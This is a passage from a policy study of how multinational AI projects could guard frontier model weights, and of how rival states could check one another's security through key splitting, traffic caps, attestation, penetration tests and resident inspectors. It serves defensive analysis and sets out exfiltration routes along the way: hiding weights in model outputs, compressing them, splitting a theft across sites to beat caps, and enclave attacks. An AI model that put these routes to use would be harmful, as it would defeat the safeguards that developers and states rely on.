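Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield criticises the comparison because CERN's work has little military use, whereas a frontier model may be a strategic asset. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent but too little compute to reach the frontier alone. The partnership would have a few core facilities and use computers in members' territory where possible, because a foreign host could exploit its physical access to the machines.

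Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. This is the most important choice for security, because publication would make guarding the weights pointless and licensing could put a copy in every member state. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that members' differing interests would make it harder to withhold models from the rest of the world. They count this as a benefit, but it could also make it harder for a partnership to keep a dangerous model closed.

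Europe is now planning a similar facility, the European Future AI Lab, which Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced on 2 December. Seven countries are backing it with public computing time, and private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The lab is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese models, so it will add a site to defend without replacing any existing ones.

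### An allied partnership with companies

Belfield's partnership would put its data centres in the United States, where American security agencies would run physical, computer and personnel security. He considers this more secure than a private project but less secure than a purely national one, because allies add espionage risks.

Users in partner countries might access the model at the central site over the internet. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could adapt the model and sell access to it. Local copies would respond faster but undo much of the benefit of pooling. With eight partner countries and one licence in each, there would be nine sites to defend instead of one. Belfield would have monitors check that licence holders did not copy the model or train it to do dangerous things.

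Zelikow and colleagues suggest a narrower coalition, built around the United States and Britain, to study the worst threats from AI and prepare defences. Private companies would do most of the work and keep control of their own models, so the coalition would not bring all the weights together. Losing the weights from some of its projects would still be unusually dangerous, because the coalition would probably need models "trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm" so that governments could learn what an enemy might build.

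The most specific recent design is in Forethought's work-in-progress research note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had examined that precedent. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. A contractor such as Anthropic or OpenAI would build the models. The founders would divide control of the encrypted weights among themselves, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project.

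Forethought's proposal would also give a share of the profits to outside countries that neither train large models without permission nor launch cyberattacks on members. A country caught stealing weights would then lose income and AI-related trade. The threat of that loss might deter a state that wants the benefits of AI more than it wants control, but probably not one that fears domination by the members.

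### Separate models under one roof

States that are unwilling to train a model together might still keep their models in the same building. Each would own its model, hold its own keys and decide who could copy the weights, while the host provided the building, power and guards. Estonia already keeps copies of important government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent.

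In nuclear policy, President Eisenhower proposed a related idea in 1953, an international bank that would hold fissile material. His proposal led to the creation of the IAEA instead, but since 2019 the agency has owned a small reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan.

Shared hosting avoids most disputes over who may use a model, and members could agree on one standard of physical security. Each state could vet its own technicians, but it would have to trust the host's guards and engineers. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let another country host its best working model on those terms. Hosting seems more plausible for models that a treaty has taken out of use. Under a halt, for example, governments might agree not to run their most dangerous models but refuse to destroy them. A shared vault could then store the encrypted files.

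| Design | Who holds the weights | Who may copy them | Who vets staff | Rule for a departing member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | The consortium, at one isolated site | No right for members | The consortium | None |
| Belfield | The partnership, in the United States | Possibly one licence holder per country | US security agencies | Allies may withdraw, but no rule on copies |
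| Zelikow and colleagues | Mostly private companies | Not settled | Companies, with government help | None |
| Forethought | Founders jointly, in encrypted form | Release needs a two-thirds majority | Not settled | None in the draft treaty |
| Secure hosting | Each owner, at the host's site | The owner | The owner for technicians, the host for guards | Owner removes or deletes its files |

### Whose vetting counts

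A joint project cannot simply hire citizens of one country. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. Zelikow and colleagues say enough staff must believe their work makes many countries safer rather than merely advancing the interests of one.

Conventional vetting makes it harder to staff a joint facility with people from several countries. Belfield notes that many government facilities require citizenship, and some exclude people with close friends or family in hostile states, because a foreign intelligence service could threaten those friends or relatives. Staff may also need permission to attend conferences abroad. In the United States, a private company that refused to hire non-citizens could be breaking discrimination law unless the government required the restriction.

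If each member vets its own people, the project's security depends on the vetting done by the least careful member. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the wartime Manhattan Project, was a German refugee who had become a British citizen. He arrived with the British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance about him. Excluding foreigners would not have solved the problem, because other spies in the project were American. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, with its 130,000 workers, as proof that secrets can be kept, but the project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union even though it kept them from the public.

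The number of people with access probably matters more than their nationality. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance per year of passing the weights to a government, the yearly chance of a leak is about 3% with 30 people. It rises to more than 16% with 180 people, which is the total if nine members each insist on access for 20 of their own staff. The receiving government might well be a member that wants its own copy, so even staff who are loyal to a partner country could leak the weights.

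### Splitting the keys

Members that distrust one another can encrypt the weights and split the key among themselves so that no member can decrypt the weights alone. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses simple algebra.

Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The system picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. One member gets the point (1, 11), another gets (2, 15) and the last gets (3, 19). Any two members can use their points to work out the line, and the key is the value of y where x is zero. A member with only one point learns nothing useful, because lines through that point can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use huge numbers and a form of arithmetic that ensures a single point reveals nothing at all about the key.

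Forethought's design would require two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine, to act together to recover the key. The line becomes a curve that takes six points to determine, so five founders pooling their points would learn nothing about the key. With a related technique, the founders can each do part of the decryption without assembling the whole key in one place.

Key shares can conflict with voting rights, however. The United States would have 52% of the votes in Forethought's project, so it could block any formal decision to release weights. But the other eight founders would hold more than enough key shares to decrypt the weights without the United States, so it would probably demand an extra layer of encryption with a key of its own. Forethought's draft treaty doesn't mention split keys, so the founders would have to add them.

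Instead of splitting a key, the parties could split the model itself. *Shared Model Governance* describes a scheme in which each party holds some of a model's parameters, and examines how hard it would be for someone with only part of the model to restore its original performance. Key shares are useless to a thief who has fewer than the threshold number, but a large part of a model might save the thief much of the cost of training.

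### Once the model is running

Split keys protect stored weights well, but running the model requires loading usable weights into the chips' memory, where anyone who controls the chips may be able to copy them. Methods that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it are still impractical for large neural networks, according to *Shared Model Governance*.

This is a serious gap in Forethought's design, because half of the project's compute would be in the United States. Once six founders had approved running the model there, the United States would physically control machines containing the unlocked weights and would no longer need anyone's key.

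Secure enclaves on the chips make it harder for a dishonest technician to copy the weights, but they may not stop a host government that can take the server apart. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from protected server processors.

Forethought would also give every founder's leaders a kill switch for the data centres. A switch can stop a host from using the project's chips, but it cannot delete a copy of the weights the host has already moved elsewhere. The switch also lets one angry or careless member shut everything down. A milder variant would let each founder disable only its own share of the chips.

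The members could instead run different parts of the model in different countries, so that no site ever had all of it. Each token would have to pass through every site in turn. With nine sites and 80 milliseconds between them, one token would take about 0.7 seconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 12 minutes. The system could work on many answers at once, so the delay might be tolerable for slow scientific work, but it would be far too long for most other uses and for training.

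### When a member leaves

A member that has only used the model over the internet loses its access when it leaves. A departing member whose licensed company holds the weights is much harder to deal with, because it could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Members should therefore agree on what happens when one of them leaves before they decide who may hold copies.

If a member leaves and the decryption key was split among the members, those remaining can issue new shares and encrypt the weights again with a new key. They must also destroy every file encrypted with the old key, because several departing members could later pool their old shares and decrypt one. A departing host country would also have the machines.

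Staff who leave a joint facility also take knowledge with them. After the Second World War, the United States shut Britain out of its nuclear weapons work, but British scientists who had been at Los Alamos knew enough to help their country test a bomb in 1952. Hausenloy and colleagues propose non-compete clauses to bar former staff from similar projects. A scientist's home government could easily ignore such a clause if it had left the consortium and wanted its own model.

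### What Urenco's experience suggests

Uranium enrichment is the closest precedent for a multinational project with a secret worth stealing. In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop gas centrifuges together through the company Urenco. These machines spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that can fuel reactors or, at higher concentrations, bombs.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972 that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. He had passed only a limited security check. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo enrichment site helping to translate secret German centrifuge designs. A colleague became suspicious of Khan and reported him. The firm moved him to less sensitive work in 1975, but by the end of that year he had left for Pakistan with designs and lists of suppliers. Pakistan used them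 to build an enrichment programme, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Khan took information rather than centrifuges, so an inspector counting machines or weighing uranium would have found nothing missing. Copying model weights would also leave nothing missing. The case also shows how a partnership spreads secrets beyond its main sites. Khan got in through a contractor, and the designs needed translating because the partners worked in different languages. In a joint AI project, the equivalent weak points would be cloud hosts, testers and the companies that maintain its equipment.

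Urenco's later plants gave host countries less access to the technology. A separate company, which Urenco now co-owns with the French nuclear industry, makes the centrifuges for plants in New Mexico and southern France. It supplies them as "black boxes", so the host gets enriched uranium without learning how to build the machines.

The lesson for AI is to share a model's outputs but keep its weights at a guarded site. Sending weights to licence holders is riskier than shipping reactor fuel from a central enrichment plant, to which Belfield compares it. A power station uses up its fuel and cannot turn it into another enrichment plant, whereas a licence holder with the weights has the whole model and can copy it without limit. The model's outputs are more like reactor fuel, although even they can be used to train another model through distillation.

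Black boxes also work better for centrifuges than for weights. A host that opened a sealed centrifuge would risk leaving traces, and would still need special materials, skilled engineers and probably years of work to build its own. Pakistan needed several years even with the designs Khan stole. But a host that read the weights out of a chip's memory would have a working model as soon as it loaded them onto other chips.

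## How one state could check the security of another's developers

A state that promises to protect its frontier weights will want evidence that the other parties are protecting theirs. Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns compute. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a few years of serious effort could let states verify rules about what data centres compute. Checking that nobody can steal a model from those data centres is a different and in most respects harder problem.

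### Why security is harder to check than compute

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it will struggle to prove that it lacks one. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. Security is also hard to prove, because a laboratory is secure only if it has no weakness that an attacker could use. An inspector can show that a laboratory is insecure by finding one serious weakness, but an inspector who finds none may have missed one.

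If inspectors have accounted for 95% of a country's known chips, secret training on those chips can use at most the other 5%. But if they have accounted for 19 of the 20 copies of a model's weights, the missing copy still contains the whole model.

A laboratory's security can also change within days of passing an inspection, for example if it installs a faulty update, hires a spy or connects a new cloud host. A record of no known thefts is little help, because a theft may have gone undetected.

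The inspecting state may be the one most likely to steal the weights, and what it learns about a laboratory's defences could help it do so. Governments have resisted inspections for similar reasons. Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime.

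An inspecting state that discovers a weakness must also choose between reporting it and using it. Intelligence agencies already face a version of this problem. An agency that has broken into a rival's laboratory has strong evidence that the laboratory is insecure, but revealing that evidence could expose how the agency got in.

Inspectors checking a developer's security have an advantage over those looking for hidden chips. A state hides chips for its own benefit, but it is usually a victim when its developer loses weights, so inspectors will more often be looking for carelessness or cost-cutting than for deliberate deception. The exception is a government that secretly wants to pass weights to an ally. It controls the buildings and has power over the staff, so it could almost certainly find a way.

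### What developers, auditors and testers can report

Methods for checking a developer's security range from reading its own statements to stationing inspectors beside its data centre. More intrusive methods tend to provide better evidence, but they also give a hostile inspector more opportunities to compromise the developer's security.

| Method | What the inspecting state observes | Attackers it leaves out | Readiness |
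|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The developer's account of its defences | Any attacker the developer ignores or underestimates | Ready |
| Third-party audit | Findings on settings, logs and procedures | Those using flaws unknown to the auditor | Ready between allies |
| Staff vetting rules | Rules, sample records and numbers of people with access | Vetted staff who change sides, and the host government | Rules ready, proof of compliance weak |
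| Agreed penetration test | Whether a chosen team got in, or got data out | Those with more skill, time or money than the team | Tests ready, joint rules lacking |
| Traffic measurement | How much data leaves a site | Insiders carrying storage devices | Caps in use, shared meters still to build |
| Cameras and seals | Doors, server racks and cables | Remote hackers | Mature, but needs adapting |
| Hardware attestation | Signed statements about the software on a chip | States that can attack the chip itself | Ready for commercial use only |
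| Resident inspectors | Daily operations | Remote hackers | Precedents exist, politically difficult |

The easiest method is for developers to declare their security measures. Anthropic, for example, has published a description of its controls, including limits on the software that staff computers can run and procedures for approving changes to its systems. It also reserved the right to change these measures, so a treaty would need to require developers to update their declarations. A declaration shows only what the developer claims, but it gives inspectors specific claims to check.

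Employees can do some of this checking. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among six largely independent ways to verify AI rules. They warn that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. Poor security may be easier to expose this way than a secret training run, since dozens of engineers might know about a weakness and few would have a patriotic reason to hide it.

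An auditor can read the logs, check the settings and watch staff follow the procedures. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or international body examines the site itself, from indirect verification through the host's own regulators. Inspecting states tend to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information, while host states tend to prefer indirect verification because it protects their secrets. Peer review is a possible compromise. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already use it by sending experts to evaluate one another.

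An audit would show that certain measures were in place on the days of the visit, but it would not reveal a software flaw known only to a foreign intelligence agency. Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of safety and security inspections as "medium", but the main obstacle between rivals would be finding an auditor both Washington and Beijing would let in.

Vetting rules are meant to guard against malicious insiders. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts staff into five levels, with basic checks at the bottom and interviews of the employee and their referees at the top. Only people at the top level may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and they must go in pairs. An inspector could read these rules, sample the records and test whether one person can open the door to these areas alone, but could not observe loyalty. The standard, which is still a draft, also leaves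 open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

Harack and colleagues doubt that a state could prove it was applying such rules faithfully. It could disclose a lot about how it manages staff while influencing them through threats or loyalty tests that the inspector never sees. It would also struggle to prove that nobody outside the vetted group had access.

Penetration tests give better evidence because someone actually attacks the system. The parties would agree on the team, its budget, its time limit and where it starts. Suppose the inspecting state thinks there is an even chance that a laboratory has a serious hole, and that a good team would find such a hole 60% of the time. A clean report would lower the chance to about 29%. A second clean report, from an equally good, independent team, would lower it to about 14%. These figures apply only to holes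 that such teams could find.

A more useful test might start with the attacker already inside. The SL5 draft calls for regular exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out. The parties could plant a file of random numbers as large as the real weights, give the testers an administrator's password, and time how long they take to get the file out. The real weights would not be at risk, and the result would reveal little about the outer defences. Companies routinely buy penetration tests, but rival states would first have to agree who could join the team and who could read the report before the developer had fixed the flaws.

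### A cap on outgoing traffic

Measuring how much data leaves a building avoids much of this guesswork. A 1,000 GB set of weights contains 8 trillion bits, which a line carrying 1 gigabit per second can move in about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer takes about 93 days.

| Total outgoing rate | Time to copy 1,000 GB | Time if the thief first compresses it to a quarter of the size |
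|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

These times don't depend on how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no one can have stolen more than 10 GB from it. An inspecting state could therefore check a cap on outgoing data by putting a meter on every outgoing line, without learning anything about the passwords, software or guards inside. It would need to know that it had found every line, and roughly how large the weights were. A declared minimum size would be enough to calculate the shortest time a theft could take.

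Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* sets a longer-term aim of making the company's existing traffic limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected, even with much of the company's network compromised. The SL5 draft would enforce such limits in hardware, so that they would still work if all detection failed.

A meter shared by two rivals would need new equipment that both could examine. This equipment should be simpler than most verification hardware because it only has to count. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring devices separate from the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. The devices need not be made in the most advanced chip factories, so the two sides could manufacture them together.

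A strict cap on outgoing data suits an internal research model better than a popular chatbot, which must send out far more data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) observe that a provider's data centres often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. In their example, the thief could extract a model of about 1,000 GB this way in roughly a day.

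One way to limit the theft of weights hidden in a model's answers is to check those answers on a separate, trusted server. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so a trusted server with the same model and seed should choose almost exactly the same words. Small differences in arithmetic between machines cause some innocent variation, and a thief can hide data only within that variation. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method left less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic available for smuggling. At that rate, stealing a 1,000 GB model would take more than 200 days.

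Rinberg and colleagues calculated that figure from tests on much smaller models, so it may not hold exactly for a frontier model. The bigger difficulty for an agreement between rivals is that the checking server needs its own copy of the weights. The server would have to stay inside the developer's site, and the inspecting state would have to trust it.

Compression can make a strict cap more tolerable, because text generally shrinks more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker "gateway" model, which would write out the full text for the user.

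### What the cap leaves out

Compression also helps thieves by reducing the amount of data they need to upload. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this danger but still ranks strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. Inspectors should therefore base their calculations on the smallest version of the model that would be worth stealing.

The cap on outgoing data has to apply to all of a developer's sites together, including its cloud hosts, rather than to each building separately. If ten sites each held a full copy of the model and had their own limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and have the whole model in about nine days.

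Even a well-enforced cap only delays a theft. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a leak lasting days or weeks gives a security team time to respond, while one lasting many months may leave the thief with an outdated model. A treaty that halts training would need a lower cap than one that lets it continue, because stolen models go out of date more slowly during a halt.

The largest gap is theft by an insider with physical access. A drive that holds 1,000 GB fits in a pocket, and a meter on the network cannot detect it. The SL5 draft also requires staff to use encrypted physical media to move anything too large for the cap, so some drives would leave the building for legitimate reasons, and inspectors would have to count them.

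The bandwidth cap also barely protects algorithmic secrets. At 1 megabit per second, a megabyte of code describing a new training method could leave in eight seconds. The SL5 draft acknowledges that the cap depends on the protected model being much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If it isn't, the developer must use other controls.

### Watching the building and the chips

Cameras and seals could cover some of the physical routes. A seal on a server rack or traffic meter shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera at the exit records people carrying out equipment. Harack and colleagues suggest adding infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and motion sensors. They argue that such a system, if implemented correctly, could detect tampering without revealing what the chips were computing.

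Barnett and colleagues rate both periodic inspection and continuous monitoring of data centres as "high" in technological readiness, but for tracking chips. A camera that reliably detects someone removing a server may miss someone carrying out model weights on a pocket-sized drive.

Security staff may also object to the cameras, since the SL5 draft bans cameras and microphones from the most secure areas. Other sensors carry risks too. Harack and colleagues note that measuring a chip's power use a thousand times a second can leak data from it, even when the chip has features meant to keep its work confidential. One compromise would be to put cameras outside the doors and simple seals, which transmit nothing, on the equipment inside. Harack and colleagues say it's still unclear how anyone could monitor a highly secure facility continuously without weakening its security.

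Hardware attestation produces more precise evidence. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip loads its software, it computes a short fingerprint of that software and signs it with the key. The inspecting state compares the fingerprint with that of a program both sides have approved. A match is evidence that the chip is running that program, which might keep the weights encrypted whenever they are outside the chip. Such a program can protect the weights even from an attacker who has taken over the rest of the server.

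In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration of related technology in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how several organisations could inspect code together and then run it on their private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but says it might be "foolhardy" to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

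A state with physical control of a chip might extract its key and forge the statements. The SL5 draft notes that commercial AI chips are not designed to resist physical attack, and that current chips cannot stop an attacker from combining several individually authorised operations to get data out. Each government would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be in the rival's country. Checking an advanced chip's entire structure would destroy it, according to Harack and colleagues. Barnett and colleagues rate monitoring through hardware mechanisms as "low" in readiness.

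Attestation also covers only participating chips, so it cannot rule out a second copy of the weights on a machine outside the scheme.

### Inspectors who live next door

Rival states have hosted each other's resident inspectors before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, from 1988 to 2001, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. This was practical because missiles are big, so inspectors did not need to check what people carried out by hand.

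At an AI data centre, resident inspectors would be most useful for maintaining the other checks. They could test the traffic meters, replace seals after repairs, count storage drives and request a new penetration test after a major change. This would help the checks keep up with daily changes in security, which an annual audit can't do.

Harack and colleagues expect an inspector walking through a data centre to see little beyond its layout and equipment. They worry more about scale, because inspecting millions of AI chips frequently would be infeasible. Frontier weights should be stored in far fewer places, so a small team might be able to inspect them all. The inspectors still could not see a remote intrusion that the developer's own security team had missed, and any spy among them would start with better access than most thieves have. Governments could train inspectors fairly quickly, but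 persuading a rival to let them into its best laboratory would probably take much longer.

### What nuclear inspectors check

The International Atomic Energy Agency separates these two tasks. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the agency's safeguards verify that states are not diverting nuclear technology to military purposes. Safeguards inspectors do not judge whether a site's guards could stop a thief. They compare a state's records with what they measure at its sites. If the records list 100 kilograms of material and the inspectors find 92, the state has to explain the difference.

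The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps states protect nuclear material and facilities through the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which it set up in the mid-1990s. A government can invite a team of foreign experts, who review the country's rules, usually visit one or more sites, and compare what they find with international guidance. Their reports are confidential unless the host decides to publish them. The team makes recommendations but has no power to find a state in breach.

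Confidentiality is sensible, because a list of security gaps would help a thief. But it means other governments usually learn only that a mission took place. Supplier countries sometimes check security themselves. American teams, for example, visit foreign sites that hold US-supplied nuclear material to assess how well the hosts protect it.

A similar service for AI laboratories would be worth having. The United States hosted an IPPAS mission in 2013 and China hosted one in 2017, so both have accepted foreign advice on guarding civilian nuclear sites. But an advisory service would be a poor substitute for verification. If reviewers miss a weakness at a nuclear site, the safeguards accounts should at least reveal a theft eventually, whereas AI laboratories have no equivalent check.

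### What confidence allies and rivals could reach

Allies could use nearly all of these methods. The closest allies already share intelligence and have ways of recognising one another's security clearances, and they would mostly want any weakness in a partner's laboratory fixed. Britain could probably become fairly confident that an American developer met a standard like RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most insiders. It would be less certain about SL4, but its capable signals intelligence agency could take part in the penetration tests and give a better idea of how the defences would perform against a state.

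Confidence falls quickly outside such alliances. Harack and colleagues considered agreements in which one state sends AI knowledge or a finished model to another. They found that, without general political alignment, the receiving state would have great difficulty showing that its controls on staff and equipment were systematic and sufficient. Any obligation to secure weights poses a similar problem.

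The United States and China could probably verify a few facts about declared sites: that outgoing traffic was below a cap, that the seals were intact, that nobody could enter the most secure rooms alone, and that testers had failed to get a dummy file out quickly. From this they might conclude that stealing a given model over the network would take at least three months, but not that nobody had stolen it. They would have little confidence about insiders, and almost none about copies the host had never declared.

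Better technology could improve verification, but not immediately. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make the computations in a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, with wider coverage taking one to three years. Their main schemes rely on a neutral data centre that both sides have verified and can trust to keep everyone's secrets. The most advanced verification therefore requires a level of security that no civilian AI data centre is thought to have reached.

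Better security would also make other rules easier to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, so that inspectors could monitor every use of the model by watching that site. It includes protection against weight theft among the measures that states need to start developing early.

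Whether these checks give a rival enough confidence depends on what it fears. If Washington fears that terrorists will steal a model from a Chinese laboratory, a verified traffic cap would be useful evidence, and China has its own reasons to guard against the insiders that the cap doesn't stop. These checks would offer little reassurance if Washington suspects that Beijing will secretly give the weights to another government. Negotiators should therefore put the measurable duties, such as traffic caps and two-person access, into the part of the treaty that states verify, and leave the rest to confidential reviews.

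## Inspecting a laboratory without creating a new leak

Inspectors can use a traffic cap or an intact seal as evidence of how hard a model would be to steal, but they need more intrusive access to check a limit on training or deployment. To confirm that a country trained a model with no more than 10^24 FLOP, or that its data centres run only approved models, they would want to examine the code, training data, checkpoints and chips. All of these are worth stealing, and the inspectors usually work for a rival country. *Who Watches?*, a study of arms control agreements, found that the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms.

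*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this conflict can keep getting worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also infer from routine reports how often a laboratory runs experiments. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

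Researchers hope to resolve the conflict between inspection and secrecy through confidentiality-preserving verification, which tests secret data and reveals only the result. Daley thinks it is still conjecture whether this would work against a state.

### Six layers and what each could expose

Baker and colleagues define a leak as any unauthorised access, whether or not the information becomes public. Access used only to verify compliance with agreed rules counts as authorised. A developer can therefore load a checkpoint into an agreed test machine without causing a leak, but an inspector who copies the checkpoint causes one even if nobody else sees it. A treaty would have to specify who may see which files and for what purpose.

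The paper's six layers are separate ways of checking how a state uses large numbers of AI chips. The third column of the table below applies the paper's definition to each layer.

| Layer | Evidence | How secrets could escape | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | An attacker breaks the chip's protections | Probably possible to circumvent today |
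| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The tap contains a hidden transmitter | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors, with re-running of work | Power use, and whether declared results are reproducible | Sensors pick up too much, or the test machines leak | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Staff disclose more than the violation | Ready, effectiveness unclear |
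| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Questions stray beyond the agreed subject | Ready, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies can obtain | The spying is itself unauthorised access | In use, effectiveness unclear |

The last layer is hard to reconcile with an agreement to protect weights, because a spy who copies a checkpoint to see whether it breaks the rules has also stolen a model.

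Baker and colleagues think all six layers could eventually work, but expect that states could get around the technical ones until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Features built into chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind, and some hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

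Network taps avoid that expense but complicate weight security. A tap between chips is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key. A laboratory that encrypts weights as they move between chips would therefore have to weaken that protection or confine the keys to machines it supervises.

The layers also cover only large-scale activity, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of high-end chips over several months, so even if they worked perfectly, they could miss a stolen model running on sixteen chips.

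For checks that need the weights themselves, Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides secure. The inspecting state supplies the machines and guards them against tampering. The host controls the room around them, blocking radio signals, stopping operators from carrying out storage devices and limiting what data leaves over wired connections. Each side protects what it cares about, so neither has to trust the other's safeguards.

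### Testing a model inside a protected processor

A developer might submit a harmless model for safety tests and then deploy a dangerous one. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to prevent this with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a processor. The two sides first agree on the test program. The processor then runs the tests and, as in hardware attestation, signs a hash of the weights and the code, a fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit. If the deployed model has the same hash, it is the model that passed the tests.

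In such a test, the developer can keep its weights secret while the inspecting state does the same with its questions. Harack notes that a test of biological weapons knowledge may itself contain dangerous information, and that a developer who sees the questions can train the model to pass the test.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this method mostly solved in principle and estimated that proof of matching models would take another one to four years. They were much less confident about using it between rival states. Nvidia didn't design its version to stop advanced physical attacks, and AI chips had not had enough real-world testing to establish their security. If existing chips have flaws that nobody can fix, reliable tests could be several years away. The TEE.fail attack supports their caution, since academics carried it out and a government can spend far more than they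 did.

A secure chip would not be enough either. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that a program running in a protected environment can still send data over the network or write it to a disk. The developer therefore has to examine what the test program does, as well as confirm that it is the right program. This gets harder when evaluators want to retrain the model or study its internals, because the parties must then approve much more complicated code.

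If the technology isn't ready, Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors substantial access to the code, or even stealing the model through cyber-espionage to test it. An agreement on weight security could hardly permit such theft.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature. He argues that equipment should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, and need not make it impossible. That is a sensible standard for the inspecting state, which can respond when it discovers a broken seal, but it is much less useful to a developer, which can't recover copied weights.

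### One inspection, step by step

Suppose two rivals agree to run only approved models in their declared data centres. An inspection might follow the steps below, which combine Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster with a design that the forum post *If you can't trust then verify* explains for non-specialists.

1. The developer hashes the approved model's weights and gives the hash to the inspecting state. A 1,000 GB file produces a hash of just 32 bytes, from which nobody can reconstruct the weights.
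2. Taps on every line in and out of the data centre hash the prompts and answers. The inspecting state receives only these hashes, while the developer stores the originals and the settings it used.
3. The inspecting state picks some of the records at random.
4. The developer loads the weights and the chosen records into a sealed cluster on its own site.
5. The cluster checks the weights and records against their hashes. It then reruns the prompts and compares the answers.
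6. A signed "pass" or "fail" leaves the building over an optical fibre that the host can also read.

The developer can't swap in a different model at step 4, because it committed to the hash in advance. It also can't prepare only the records that show no violation, because it doesn't know which ones the inspecting state will pick.

If a fraction p of the records break the rules, k random checks will find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, regardless of the data centre's size. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports one record in a thousand.

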